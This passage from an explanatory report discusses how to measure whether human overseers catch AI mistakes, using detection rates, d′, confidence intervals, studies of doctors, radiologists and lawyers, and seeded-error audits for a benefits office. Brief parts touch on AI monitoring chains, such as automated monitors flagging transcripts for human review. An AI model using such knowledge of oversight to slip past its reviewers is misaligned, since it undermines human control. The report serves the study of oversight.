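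Studies differ in what they count as a hit, so their figures can't be compared without checking the definition. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which analysed over 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, counts following correct advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm. When people's first judgement differed from the AI's, they adopted its correct advice 34 percent of the time and rejected its wrong advice 80 percent of the time. If a hit instead means rejecting wrong advice and a false alarm means rejecting correct advice, the detection rate is 80 percent and the false-alarm rate is 66 percent. The d′ is about 0.43 under either definition, but the sign of c flips. The detection rate is high because these people mostly stuck to their own view, whether the AI was right or wrong.

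### What the numbers leave out

A low d′ does not show whether the caseworker is at fault. If the payslip is missing from the screen, the two curves will overlap almost completely for any caseworker. d′ therefore measures how well a person detects a particular set of errors using a particular display. A caseworker with a d′ of 3 on crude errors may be no better than one with a d′ of 2 on subtle ones.

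The assumption that both curves have the same width may also be false, and an office cannot test it with one pair of rates. It can learn more by asking caseworkers how sure they are about each recommendation, say on a six-point scale. It can then calculate the detection and false-alarm rates at every level of confidence and plot them against each other to produce a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. OECS recommends the area under this curve as a more robust measure for practical purposes, because it does not depend on the shape of the two bell curves. An area of 0.5 means guessing and an area of 1 means perfect discrimination.

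Finally, an overseer can flag a wrong recommendation for an unrelated reason. For example, a caseworker might flag the claim with the misread payslip because the claimant's address looked odd. Chen and colleagues guarded against this by checking whether the overseer named the requirement that the recommendation violated. In their experiment, overseers did so in 98 percent of catches. An office could do the same by asking for a one-line reason with each flag, though caseworkers who find this tedious might flag less often.

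### How readily an overseer should flag

No criterion is best for every job. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, set out a framework for work tests in which candidates use AI, and they treat checking its output as signal detection. They give the standard formula for the threshold that produces the best results on average:

β* = [P(correct) / P(wrong)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)]

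P(correct) and P(wrong) are the shares of correct and wrong outputs. V_CR and V_H are the values of a correct approval and a hit, and C_FA and C_M are the costs of a false alarm and a miss. The result, β*, is a likelihood ratio. The overseer should flag an output when the evidence is at least β* times as likely for a wrong output as for a correct one. Dividing the natural logarithm of β* by d′ gives the best value of c.

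In the benefits office, a recommendation picked at random is 49 times as likely to be correct as wrong. If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the caseworker should flag a recommendation only when the evidence outweighs those odds, making it more likely wrong than right. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the caseworker should flag whenever the chance of an error is above about 9 percent. The table shows the results for a caseworker with a d′ of 2.34.

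| Share of outputs that are wrong | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Best c | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Equal | 1.66 | 31% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 10 times | 0.68 | 69% | 3.2% |
| 2% | 49 times | 0 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.5% | 10 times | 1.28 | 46% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 10 times | −0.04 | 89% | 13% |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best threshold also gives the highest possible accuracy, 98.4 percent. At that threshold, the caseworker would miss more than two thirds of the errors. An office that rewards accuracy therefore encourages this, whether or not it means to. The caseworker's actual criterion of 0.92 would be best if a miss were nearly six times as bad as a false alarm.

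The best threshold depends on the prevalence of errors as much as on costs. If the office bought a better AI system and the share of wrong recommendations fell from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, a caseworker who adjusted to the new best threshold would catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, even if they stayed just as attentive. People often become less attentive when errors are rare. In the philosophical literature on how much evidence a conclusion needs, Kaivanto and Steel (2019) argue that nobody can set such thresholds without information about base rates. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) likewise calculates the best threshold from the probability of a target, the detector's sensitivity and the ratio of costs to benefits.

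CREATE calls the choice of an acceptable trade-off "an inherently subjective value judgment". Someone has to decide how many legitimate claims an office may delay to catch one wrongful refusal. If management doesn't decide, caseworkers will do so with their daily quotas in mind.

The overseer's own ability also matters. Berger and colleagues show that accepting more of the AI's advice improves the joint result when the AI is more accurate than the person, but a person who is more accurate than the AI does better by accepting less. In-Mind's article gives a hypothetical example in which doctors who diagnose 80 percent of cases correctly oversee a system that diagnoses 90 percent correctly. The doctors can still help if they recognise the cases the system gets wrong, but they would do harm by generally preferring their own opinion.

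Peh and colleagues conclude that a test that scores only hits "rewards suspicion". They recommend placing true but surprising statements beside the errors, and they require candidates to meet two separate objectives, catching errors and leaving correct content alone. A benefits test could include a claimant whose earnings really did double in one month. A caseworker who rejects the AI's recommendation on sight in that case has failed to check the payslip, as has one who approves everything.

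### How many errors a test needs

A caseworker who catches 12 of 20 errors has a detection rate of 60 percent, but this is a rough estimate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 36 to 81 percent. This is the exact binomial interval, which assumes the caseworker is equally likely to catch each error, independently of the others. A caseworker with a true rate of 36 percent would catch 12 or more of the 20 errors about one time in forty, and one with a true rate of 81 percent would catch 12 or fewer about as often. The Wilson interval, a common alternative that is easier to calculate, runs from 39 to 78 percent.

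The caseworker could therefore be missing most errors or catching four fifths of them. If a colleague caught 16 of the 20, the difference could easily be chance. With 100 errors and the same 60 percent detection rate, the interval would narrow to about 50 to 70 percent.

The false-alarm rate is much more precise, with a Wilson interval of 1.2 to 2.9 percent, because it rests on 980 correct recommendations. Almost all the uncertainty in d′ therefore comes from the 20 errors, and d′ plausibly lies between roughly 1.7 and 3.0. An office can also estimate this range by bootstrapping, or repeatedly resampling its own results. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI from human conversation partners, uses Wilson intervals for both rates and a bootstrap that keeps the number of cases of each kind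 fixed.

A perfect score is also weaker evidence than it appears. A caseworker with a true detection rate of 90 percent has a 35 percent chance of catching all 10 errors in a 10-error test. For a perfect score to support a claim of "at least 90 percent" with 95 percent confidence, the test must include enough errors that someone with a 90 percent rate would catch them all less than 5 percent of the time. The minimum is 29 errors, the smallest n for which 0.9ⁿ is below 0.05.

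| Seeded errors, all caught | Detection rate supported with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | At least 55% |
| 10 | At least 74% |
| 20 | At least 86% |
| 29 | At least 90% |
| 59 | At least 95% |

If overseers miss one error, the test needs 46 errors instead of 29 to support a claim that they catch "at least 90 percent", and 93 instead of 59 for "at least 95 percent". Peh and colleagues use the same arithmetic to show how rarely an AI working alone passes one of their test questions. Five runs without a pass show only that the AI passes that question less than 45 percent of the time.

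Even good overseers will often miss at least one error in a test. Someone who catches 95 percent of errors in the long run has only a 23 percent chance of catching 29 in a row. If 2 percent of recommendations are wrong, an office would have to establish the right answer for about 1,450 live claims to find 29 natural errors. Seeding errors makes it practical to test overseers on that many.

The intervals also assume that the errors in the test are a fair sample of the errors that matter. Peh and colleagues note that in performance tests generally, a person's score depends heavily on which tasks they happen to get. Testing overseers on 59 copies of the misread payslip would provide good evidence of how often they catch that error, but very little evidence of how often they catch undeclared second jobs. Confidence intervals do not include this uncertainty, so the real uncertainty is usually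 larger than calculated.

### When a rate is 0 or 100 percent

The formula for d′ gives no finite value when an overseer catches every error or raises no false alarms, because z of 0 or 1 is infinite. Peh and colleagues recommend the log-linear correction, which adds half a case to the number of flags and one case to the total. A caseworker who catches 20 out of 20 errors then has a detection rate of 20.5/21, or 97.6 percent. Another correction, given in OECS, replaces 20 out of 20 with 19.5 out of 20, or 97.5 percent.

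When a test contains few errors, the correction affects d′ as much as the caseworker's performance does. If the caseworker catches every error and the false-alarm figures stay the same, the log-linear correction gives a d′ of about 4.1 for a test with 20 errors but only 3.5 for a test with 5.

The correction can also produce a misleading result when correct outputs greatly outnumber wrong ones. For the colleague who approved all 1,000 recommendations without opening a file, it gives a detection rate of 0.5/21 and a false-alarm rate of 0.5/981. The resulting d′ of 1.3 looks like moderate ability. With equal numbers of wrong and correct outputs, the same behaviour would give a d′ of zero. An office should therefore always report the raw counts next to d′, and should not calculate d′ for someone who flagged nothing.

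### Combining results from several overseers

Most offices can't give each caseworker 59 seeded errors, so they may want to pool results across caseworkers. If ten caseworkers each see 20 different errors and together catch 120 of the 200, the interval for the office's detection rate narrows to about 53 to 67 percent. The pooled result is useful for estimating how many errors the team misses.

A pooled detection rate is a poor guide to any individual's performance. All ten caseworkers might catch 12 errors each, or five might catch 18 each while the other five catch 6. The office's rate is 60 percent in both cases, but in the second, a claimant's protection depends on which caseworker handles the file. Chen and colleagues tested five AI overseers and found that each step towards a more elaborate account of supposed checking raised the pooled odds of a false alarm by about 44 percent. Three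 models accounted for most of this increase, while the other two barely changed.

Pooling can also distort d′. OECS describes one person who recognises 84 percent of old faces and wrongly recognises 16 percent of new ones, and another whose rates are 98 and 50 percent. Both have a d′ of about 2, and they differ only in how readily they say yes. Averaging their rates first gives 91 and 33 percent, and a d′ of 1.8, lower than either person's. Calculating d′ for each overseer and then averaging is better. When there is little data per overseer, a hierarchical model can estimate d′ for everyone at once and pull extreme scores towards the group average.

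Adding caseworkers doesn't make up for having too few errors. If all ten see the same 20 seeded errors, the office has 200 judgements but only 20 errors, and one unusually obvious error affects ten results. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by treating their 19 tasks, rather than their 4,551 judgements, as the independent units when they calculated uncertainty.

Averages across claimants can also hide differences between groups. *Using machine bias to measure human bias* (2024) describes how researchers who study algorithmic bias increasingly compare false-positive rates between groups, and an office can do the same for its caseworkers. If a fifth of claims come from non-UK nationals, an overall false-alarm rate of 1.8 percent could be the average of 1 percent for UK nationals and 5 percent for non-UK nationals, weighted by their share of claims.

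### Weighting errors by severity

A plain detection rate counts a payment that is £2 too low the same as a wrongful refusal that leaves a family without income. Suppose 4 of the 20 errors are wrongful refusals and 16 are small miscalculations. One caseworker catches no refusals and 12 miscalculations, and another catches all 4 refusals and 8 miscalculations, so both have a detection rate of 60 percent. If a refusal counts ten times as much as a miscalculation, their weighted rates are 21 and 86 percent.

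The weights, like the harm assigned to a miss, are a value judgement, and an office should set them before it sees the results. Even then, many small catches can offset a disastrous miss in a weighted average. Medical exams have the same problem. Peh and colleagues cite data from one medical school where many students with high overall marks had missed actions essential to patient safety. Some licensing exams therefore fail a candidate for certain critical errors, whatever the other marks.

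Peh and colleagues use a similar rule, under which a serious failure caps the result instead of deducting points. An error counts as serious only if it meets several conditions. One is that a competent person working without AI would almost never make it. That condition suits a test of professional work better than an audit of oversight, because a tired but competent caseworker could misread a four-week payslip, and the claimant would still lose a month's money. For oversight, the harm to the person affected seems a better basis for deciding which errors are serious.

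The test also needs enough serious errors to measure their detection rate separately. For the caseworker who caught all 4 wrongful refusals, the office can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the detection rate is at least about 47 percent. To show with the same confidence that caseworkers catch at least 90 percent of wrongful refusals, the office would need 29 wrongful refusals in the test, however many small miscalculations it also contained.

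## What experiments have found about people checking AI output

Few experiments report a detection rate, so a benefits office has little evidence of what rate to expect from its caseworkers. Researchers more often record whether the final decision was right, which depends on what the person already knew as well as on whether they caught the AI's mistake. Many also leave out false alarms. The results are still useful because in most of these experiments the researchers knew exactly which outputs were wrong, usually having planted the errors themselves.

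### Doctors checking AI drafts

The experiment most like a caseworker's afternoon is by Biro and colleagues (2025), and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes it. Twenty practising primary-care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' online messages, edited them as they saw fit and "sent" them in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

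- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that took a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug

At most 35 percent of the 20 doctors caught any given error in the AI's drafts, and only five caught the ketoacidosis. One doctor corrected all four errors, and each of the others sent at least one uncorrected. Afterwards, 90 percent said they trusted the AI's performance and 75 percent believed the drafts were safe to use.

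Between 35 and 45 percent of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least 65 percent missed each error, so at least a fifth must have edited each faulty draft but left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as a sign of careful review would have counted these doctors as careful reviewers.

The figures are rough because they come from 20 doctors and four errors, only one of each kind. Five catches out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from 11 to 47 percent. Medical Economics gives no false-alarm rate.

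Doctors seem to do better when checking notes of their own consultations. *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. One likely reason is that the doctor was in the room and remembers what the patient said, while the doctors in the message experiment had to judge from a few lines of text whether the draft had missed something.

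Studies of newer AI note-takers often rely on the same doctors to find and report errors. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used such a tool for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them for hallucinations, omissions, bias and material that did not belong. This is a sensible way to monitor a tool, but the count leaves out any error that a physician overlooks.

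### Radiologists given wrong advice

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 written breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Each case had two versions, one with a sound estimate and one with a wrong estimate that differed from the sound one by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw only one version of each case, and half of the 300 evaluations involved a wrong estimate. The residents recommended a next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

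The result is much less alarming for advanced residents than the older mammogram study discussed earlier (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) would suggest. The 27 radiologists in that study believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the first 10 suggestions were always right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

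| Readers | Correct with sound advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents (2026) | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents (2026) | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Inexperienced radiologists (2023) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists (2023) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists (2023) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Differences between the tasks probably explain why residents in their fourth or fifth year resisted bad advice better than very experienced radiologists. The residents read written descriptions of the findings, while the radiologists had to interpret the images themselves. The residents also saw wrong estimates about half the time, which gave them good reason to distrust the AI, whereas the radiologists started with ten correct suggestions in a row.

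The early-stage residents also had less confidence in the AI estimate when it was wrong. Their median rating on a five-point scale was 3, compared with 4 when the estimate was sound. Many apparently suspected a problem but still made the wrong recommendation. In cases of cancer, their accuracy fell from 92 to 48 percent.

Radiologists can be better at correcting an AI's errors than a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a 2026 study, a radiologist checked a first reading of each mammogram, made by either an AI system or a colleague. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader, at 80.8 percent against 85.0 percent, because the AI's first readings included more false alarms.

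Experiments with planted errors also provide little evidence about whether people do better with the AI overall. *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* (2026) compared radiologists' diagnoses from brain MRI findings with and without a summary by DeepSeek-R1, a language model. With the summary, the radiologists changed 25.6 percent of their diagnoses, and about four in five of those changes were right. Based on the published counts, their accuracy rose from about 77 to 93 percent, although with the AI they got wrong about 6 percent of the diagnoses they had got right alone. A hospital could reasonably accept that trade-off and still want to identify the patients whose diagnoses became wrong.

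### Radiologists asked to find errors

Detection rates are much higher when finding errors is the whole task. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment in which Gertz and colleagues added common errors, such as omissions, insertions, misspellings and confusions of left and right, to a set of 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3 percent of the errors, and a group of attending physicians and residents caught 80.0 percent. Even the fastest human reader spent 25 seconds on each report. These were ordinary reporting errors from before the current generation of AI, so the rates may not apply to a fluent draft with a plausible but false finding.

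*RadMatch* (2026) provides newer evidence, including a rare measurement of false alarms. Four radiologists marked errors in reports without knowing how many the researchers had injected. In 32 readings of reports with no injected errors, they marked only three errors, none of them significant. They marked an average of 2.7 errors on reports with three or four injected errors, and 4.2 on reports with five to seven. Even if every error they marked was an injected one, they must have missed at least a tenth of the injected errors in the first group and about a sixth in the second.

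The researchers meant every injected error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71 percent of the made-up findings they logged to be insignificant. An office that seeds errors could have the same problem if caseworkers notice mistakes but think them too trivial to report.

### People who research the AI's answer

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested independent fact-checking as a possible remedy. Their participants were not experts in the subject, so they were in the same position as anyone who oversees a system that knows more than they do.

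In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions on medicine, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. They guessed the answer, questioned a chatbot (GPT-3.5) for as long as they liked, then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the chatbot's direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four. Participants knew the chatbot was usually but not always right.

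People's accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, still below the 75 percent they would have scored by copying the chatbot. They answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases in which the chatbot's direct answer was wrong, a detection rate of 37.5 percent. The overall accuracy implies that they answered incorrectly in about 18 percent of the cases in which the chatbot was right.

The 37.5 percent overstates how often participants caught errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the chatbot argued for the right answer during the conversation, so there was no longer much of an error to catch, and some of the others involved luck or slips in entering the answer. In 40 cases, or 21 percent of all the wrong answers, participants got the chatbot to contradict itself or worked out the right answer by questioning it from different angles.

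In the second experiment, participants worked under better conditions. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, paid them well and let them search the web for about 20 minutes per question, on 48 questions over several weeks. Each question came with an answer and an argument from GPT-4, and the answer was wrong a quarter of the time. After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer than before, including when it was wrong. This was also true of participants who could earn an extra $15 for every correct answer.

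Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and a person who looks up three of them and finds them correct may feel surer of the conclusion. In the example of the doubled earnings, a caseworker could make the same mistake by confirming the employer, job title and hourly wage without checking the dates on the payslip.

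Ten other people did the same research without seeing an AI answer and scored 73 percent, while the two groups that saw one scored 73 and 74 percent. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment. Because the group was small and not part of the randomised comparison, its results can't establish that the AI's answers hindered people. They do raise the possibility that a wrong AI answer hurts a good researcher about as much as a right one helps.

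### Recruiters and lenders overseeing a biased system

The experiments above all involved errors in individual outputs, whereas the Joint Research Centre's experiment, cited earlier on overseers' intentions, tested whether professionals would correct a bias that runs through a system's recommendations. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times each. About a third worked alone, a third had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

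Participants saw how the AI graded each characteristic, including gender, and the researchers told them that relying on the biased version could lead them to discriminate, but their choices still shifted. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the biased AI, which also led them to discriminate against Italians.

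This happened even though the professionals often ignored the AI. When the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to take a machine's advice algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

The experiment doesn't yield a detection rate, because no single recommendation to prefer a man could be shown to be wrong. It also paid participants based on how well the applicants they chose performed, and most would have earned more by always following the AI, whether it was fair or biased. Some may have noticed the bias and accepted it for the money, which is similar to what happens in a company with hiring targets.

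A newer experiment at the University of Washington removed some of this ambiguity by giving the qualified candidates equal credentials. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that their choices followed the bias. The researchers simulated the AI, as in the 2023 mammography experiment, so that they could control how biased it was.

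### Code and legal drafts

Software seems well suited to this research because tests can establish whether code works, but those tests can also reveal errors that people would otherwise have to notice themselves. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) planted bugs in AI-written code for 917 students on an introductory programming course in New Zealand. A second AI prompt turned each working solution into one that ran but failed at least one test. Students were more likely to edit the code directly when the bug was planted than when it came from their own unclear request, and their next attempt was more likely to succeed. The course had warned them to expect mistakes, and failed tests showed them when there was one, so the experiment measures how well they repair errors rather than whether they would have noticed them unaided.

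*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) compares AI and human code review on a collection of bugs, half of which people had found before the code was merged and half of which people had found later. Its figure that human reviewers catch 50 percent of bugs therefore results from how the collection was built, and is not an estimate of how many they usually catch. The best AI reviewer found 64.2 percent of the bugs that human review had missed, but missed about a fifth of those that human review had caught, so an organisation that could afford both would have reason to use both.

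Errors that occur naturally at work are harder to count. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) looked for signs that reviewers at one company were letting more faulty AI-written code through. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after an AI-written change than in the week after other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they may have been busier. The difference between the two figures could easily be due to chance. The result is mildly reassuring, but the researchers could not link a fix to the change that had made it necessary, and they call the result only suggestive.

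In law, the best-documented evidence is of failures. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number was growing each year. In each, whoever filed the document had failed to catch the error. We can't calculate a detection rate from these filings because nobody knows how many fabricated citations lawyers removed before filing.

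Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI could do the checking, on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with injected errors. GPT-5 found 84.4 percent of the errors, but its combined score for catches and false alarms implies that roughly six in ten of its flags were wrong, so someone would still have to review them.

Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) worried more about misleading summaries and real cases that do not support the point than about citations to nonexistent cases, which are easy to look up. One described an answer about temporary insanity in Missouri that sounded reasonable and cited a real case, but the case did not say what the AI assistant had said, an error a lawyer can catch only by reading the judgment.

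Lawyers may also learn to check AI output only after encountering its errors. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had encountered fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. This fits the earlier finding that practice on real failures works better than warnings. But the ratings are self-reported, and students who check more will also find more fabrications.

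### What makes errors easier or harder to catch

Expertise helped in most of these studies, including those of the residents and the mammogram readers. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025) also concluded that young pathologists were the most vulnerable. But even the very experienced mammogram readers got most cases wrong when the advice was wrong, and the doctors who missed the ketoacidosis were qualified and in practice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, describes a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable. The physicians with 20 hours of AI training also did worse with flawed advice.

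Evidence on time pressure is more indirect. A 2017 review that Recchia and colleagues cite found that mental workload makes automation bias worse, and Biro and colleagues suggest that overextended doctors may welcome any tool meant to ease their workload. Overseers probably need more time, but it seems to help only if they spend it looking for evidence against the AI's answer. The freelancers had 20 minutes per question, and many spent that time becoming surer of wrong answers. When the researchers explicitly allowed later participants to take longer, few did.

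Explanations may often disappoint because an explanation of why the AI is right gives the overseer one more reason to agree. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, half of the participants instead read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. They moved less towards the chatbot's answer and did better when it was wrong, without a clear loss when it was right. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher, since the chatbot was wrong on only one question in four, and the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. The approach is still one of the more promising ones here, and it is easy to try. For example, a benefits system could show the best case for paying a claim next to its recommendation to refuse it.

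Having the same AI help check its own answer was less successful. Half of the freelancers received a list of questions to research, written by GPT-4, but they did no better than the others. Experts thought only about 40 percent of the questions were likely to help a non-expert.

In both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, participants formed their own judgement before they saw the AI's, but this didn't protect them from its errors. In the chatbot experiment, their first guesses were barely better than chance, so they had little reason to stick with them. Judging first may work better for people who know the task well, but these experiments can't show that because they had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer straight away.

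Recording people's first judgements can also help show why they change their minds. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents rated mammograms and then reassessed them with AI output. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had drawn attention to something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than themselves. The final decision alone would not show the AI's influence in those cases.

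It is harder to notice what an AI draft leaves out than what it gets wrong. *For the record* makes this point about clinical notes. The ketoacidosis reply had this kind of error, since its advice on stomach bugs may have been fine and only the warning to seek urgent care was missing. But reviewers can miss visible errors too, and at least 13 of the 20 doctors let through the misspelled medication.

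### Why there is no typical detection rate

The table compares the main results. It also includes those from two experiments in earlier sections that measured false alarms. These cover the experts who reviewed AI assessments of teaching in the EduPanel study and the Estonian students who read the longer text about ChatGPT.

| Who checked what | Share of outputs that were wrong | Wrong outputs caught, or nearest measure | Correct outputs rejected |
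|---|---|---|---|
| 20 doctors, AI-drafted messages (Biro and colleagues) | 4 of 18 | At most 35% for each error | Not given |
| 192 online participants, chatbot answers (Recchia and colleagues) | 1 in 4 | 37.5% | About 18% |
| 20 residents, AI risk estimates (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | Half | Right decision despite wrong advice: 45% (early-stage), 89% (advanced) | Not measured |
| 27 radiologists, AI mammogram ratings (Dratsch and colleagues) | 12 of 40, after 10 correct | Right rating despite wrong advice: 20% to 46% | Not given |
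| Radiologists proofreading reports (Gertz and colleagues) | Errors seeded across 200 reports | 80% to 89% | Not given |
| 4 radiologists marking up reports (*RadMatch*) | Up to 7 errors per report | No matched rate | 3 entries in 32 error-free readings |
| 1,411 professionals, biased or fair AI (Gaudeul and colleagues) | Bias throughout one system | No rate; choices shifted towards the bias | No rate |
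| Experts, AI assessments of teaching (EduPanel) | Planted errors among correct outputs | 44% | 10% |
| Estonian students, ChatGPT's maths solutions | 4 of 8 | 51% | 37% |

Averaging the third column would be meaningless because the rows measure different things. A resident who makes the right recommendation despite a wrong estimate may have spotted the error or may never have looked at the estimate. A doctor who felt uneasy about a draft but sent it anyway counts as having missed the error.

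Even the three rows with both rates rank differently by detection rate than by sensitivity. The Estonian students had the highest detection rate but the lowest sensitivity. Calculated from the group totals, their d′ was about 0.4, compared with about 0.6 for the people questioning the chatbot and 1.1 for the EduPanel experts.

The researchers also chose the errors. Some wanted mistakes that could kill a patient, and others wanted maths puzzles on which ChatGPT was convincingly wrong. A different set of four messages could have doubled or halved the doctors' detection rate.

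The share of wrong outputs varies just as much. In several experiments it was between a fifth and a half, which is realistic for some work. In a large chest X-ray study described in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a 2026 review, readers accepted only 70.5 percent of AI-written preliminary reports, though they accepted only 73.3 percent of the radiologists' reports. A share of a fifth or more is far too high to be realistic for a benefits system that gets 2 percent of claims wrong, where a caseworker might go a day without seeing an error.

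Averaging the doctors' ceiling of 35 percent with the proofreading radiologists' results would give about 60 percent. That figure would overstate how many errors people catch while working through a queue of messages, and understate how many they catch when their only job is to find mistakes. A caseworker's job is probably more like working through the queue.

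## Planting known errors in live work

A benefits office that waits for natural errors will be slow to learn how many its caseworkers catch. In a seeded-error audit, the office instead mixes recommendations it knows to be wrong into a caseworker's normal queue and counts how many the caseworker flags. Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for more than twenty years.

An audit has eight steps:

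1. Collect errors that the AI system has really made.
2. Build seeds from them at several levels of difficulty.
3. Have experts confirm that each seed is wrong.
4. Mix the seeds into live work at random.
5. Record what the overseer does with each one.
6. Withdraw each seed before it can harm anyone.
7. Tell the overseer which outputs were seeds.
8. Replace seeds that people have already seen.

### Building the seeds

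The office can find past errors in successful appeals, complaints, caseworkers' corrections and its own quality checks, but these records contain only mistakes that somebody noticed. If caseworkers rarely open bank statements, the records may hold fifty misread payslips and no undeclared second jobs, even if the system misses a second job every week. To find the errors nobody noticed, the office needs experts to redo a random sample of approved claims without seeing the AI's recommendation.

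A seed repeats a past error with new details. For example, a seed in which a misread payslip doubles someone's earnings is easy to catch if the doubled figure is absurdly high for the job. It is harder to catch if the figure is plausible and only a date on the second page contradicts it.

It is hard to judge in advance how difficult a planted error will be to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was too basic, and the AI models had no trouble with it. Litvak made the errors harder partly by deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The best AI reviewer then caught 71 of the 100 errors and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were deletions.

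People seem to have a milder form of the same weakness in spotting omissions. The experts in the *EduPanel* study caught 51 percent of planted false positives, where the AI reported something that was not there, and 40 percent of planted false negatives, where it missed something that was. An office should therefore plant both false statements and omissions. It can judge how hard each error is to catch by counting how many of a few colleagues who will not take part in the audit catch it.

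At least two experts should then independently work out the right answer to each seed, and the office should drop any seed on which they disagree. They should also agree that the error matters, since radiologists in the RadMatch study judged most of the made-up findings they logged to be insignificant. Litvak did not check all 100 errors by hand. That is acceptable for demonstrating a method, but a caseworker could fairly contest a low score that depended on unchecked seeds.

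The experts also need to check that the evidence appears on the caseworker's screen. If it doesn't, the office should not count a miss against the caseworker.

To measure false alarms, the office also needs recommendations that experts have confirmed as correct, including some that look odd.

### Mixing them in, and what to tell the staff

Software should choose at random which caseworker gets each seed and when. The seed has to look like the other claims in the queue. Caseworkers would soon learn to recognise claims that have no history or that always arrive on Monday morning.

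If other checks come before the human overseer, the organisation also has to decide where to insert the seeds. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case at Anthropic, where automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week and people review about 50 of them. If the company planted seeds before the monitors ran, it would test the whole chain of checks, but hardly any seeds would reach a person. To measure the human reviewers, it would have to place seeds among the 50.

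The extra workload is modest. If one file in fifty is a seed, a caseworker who handles 40 claims a day sees about four seeds a week and does 2 percent more work. Building and confirming the seeds is probably the larger burden, because it takes up the time of the office's best experts.

A more serious objection is that the office is deceiving its own staff. This is true in the limited sense that caseworkers must not know which claims are seeds. But the office can tell them in advance that it plants errors, roughly how often, who sees the results and what happens after a low score.

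Telling staff about the planted errors gives them notice, but it doesn't amount to consent, since they can hardly opt out. An office can make the audit fairer by agreeing the rules with staff representatives and using the early results only to improve training and the display. Keeping the programme secret might give a slightly truer picture of ordinary work, but it would be hard to do for long, because the first caseworker to discover a planted error would tell the others. Staff who felt tricked might then treat every unusual claim as a trap, and the small gain in accuracy doesn't seem worth that risk.

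### Recording the response and withdrawing the seed

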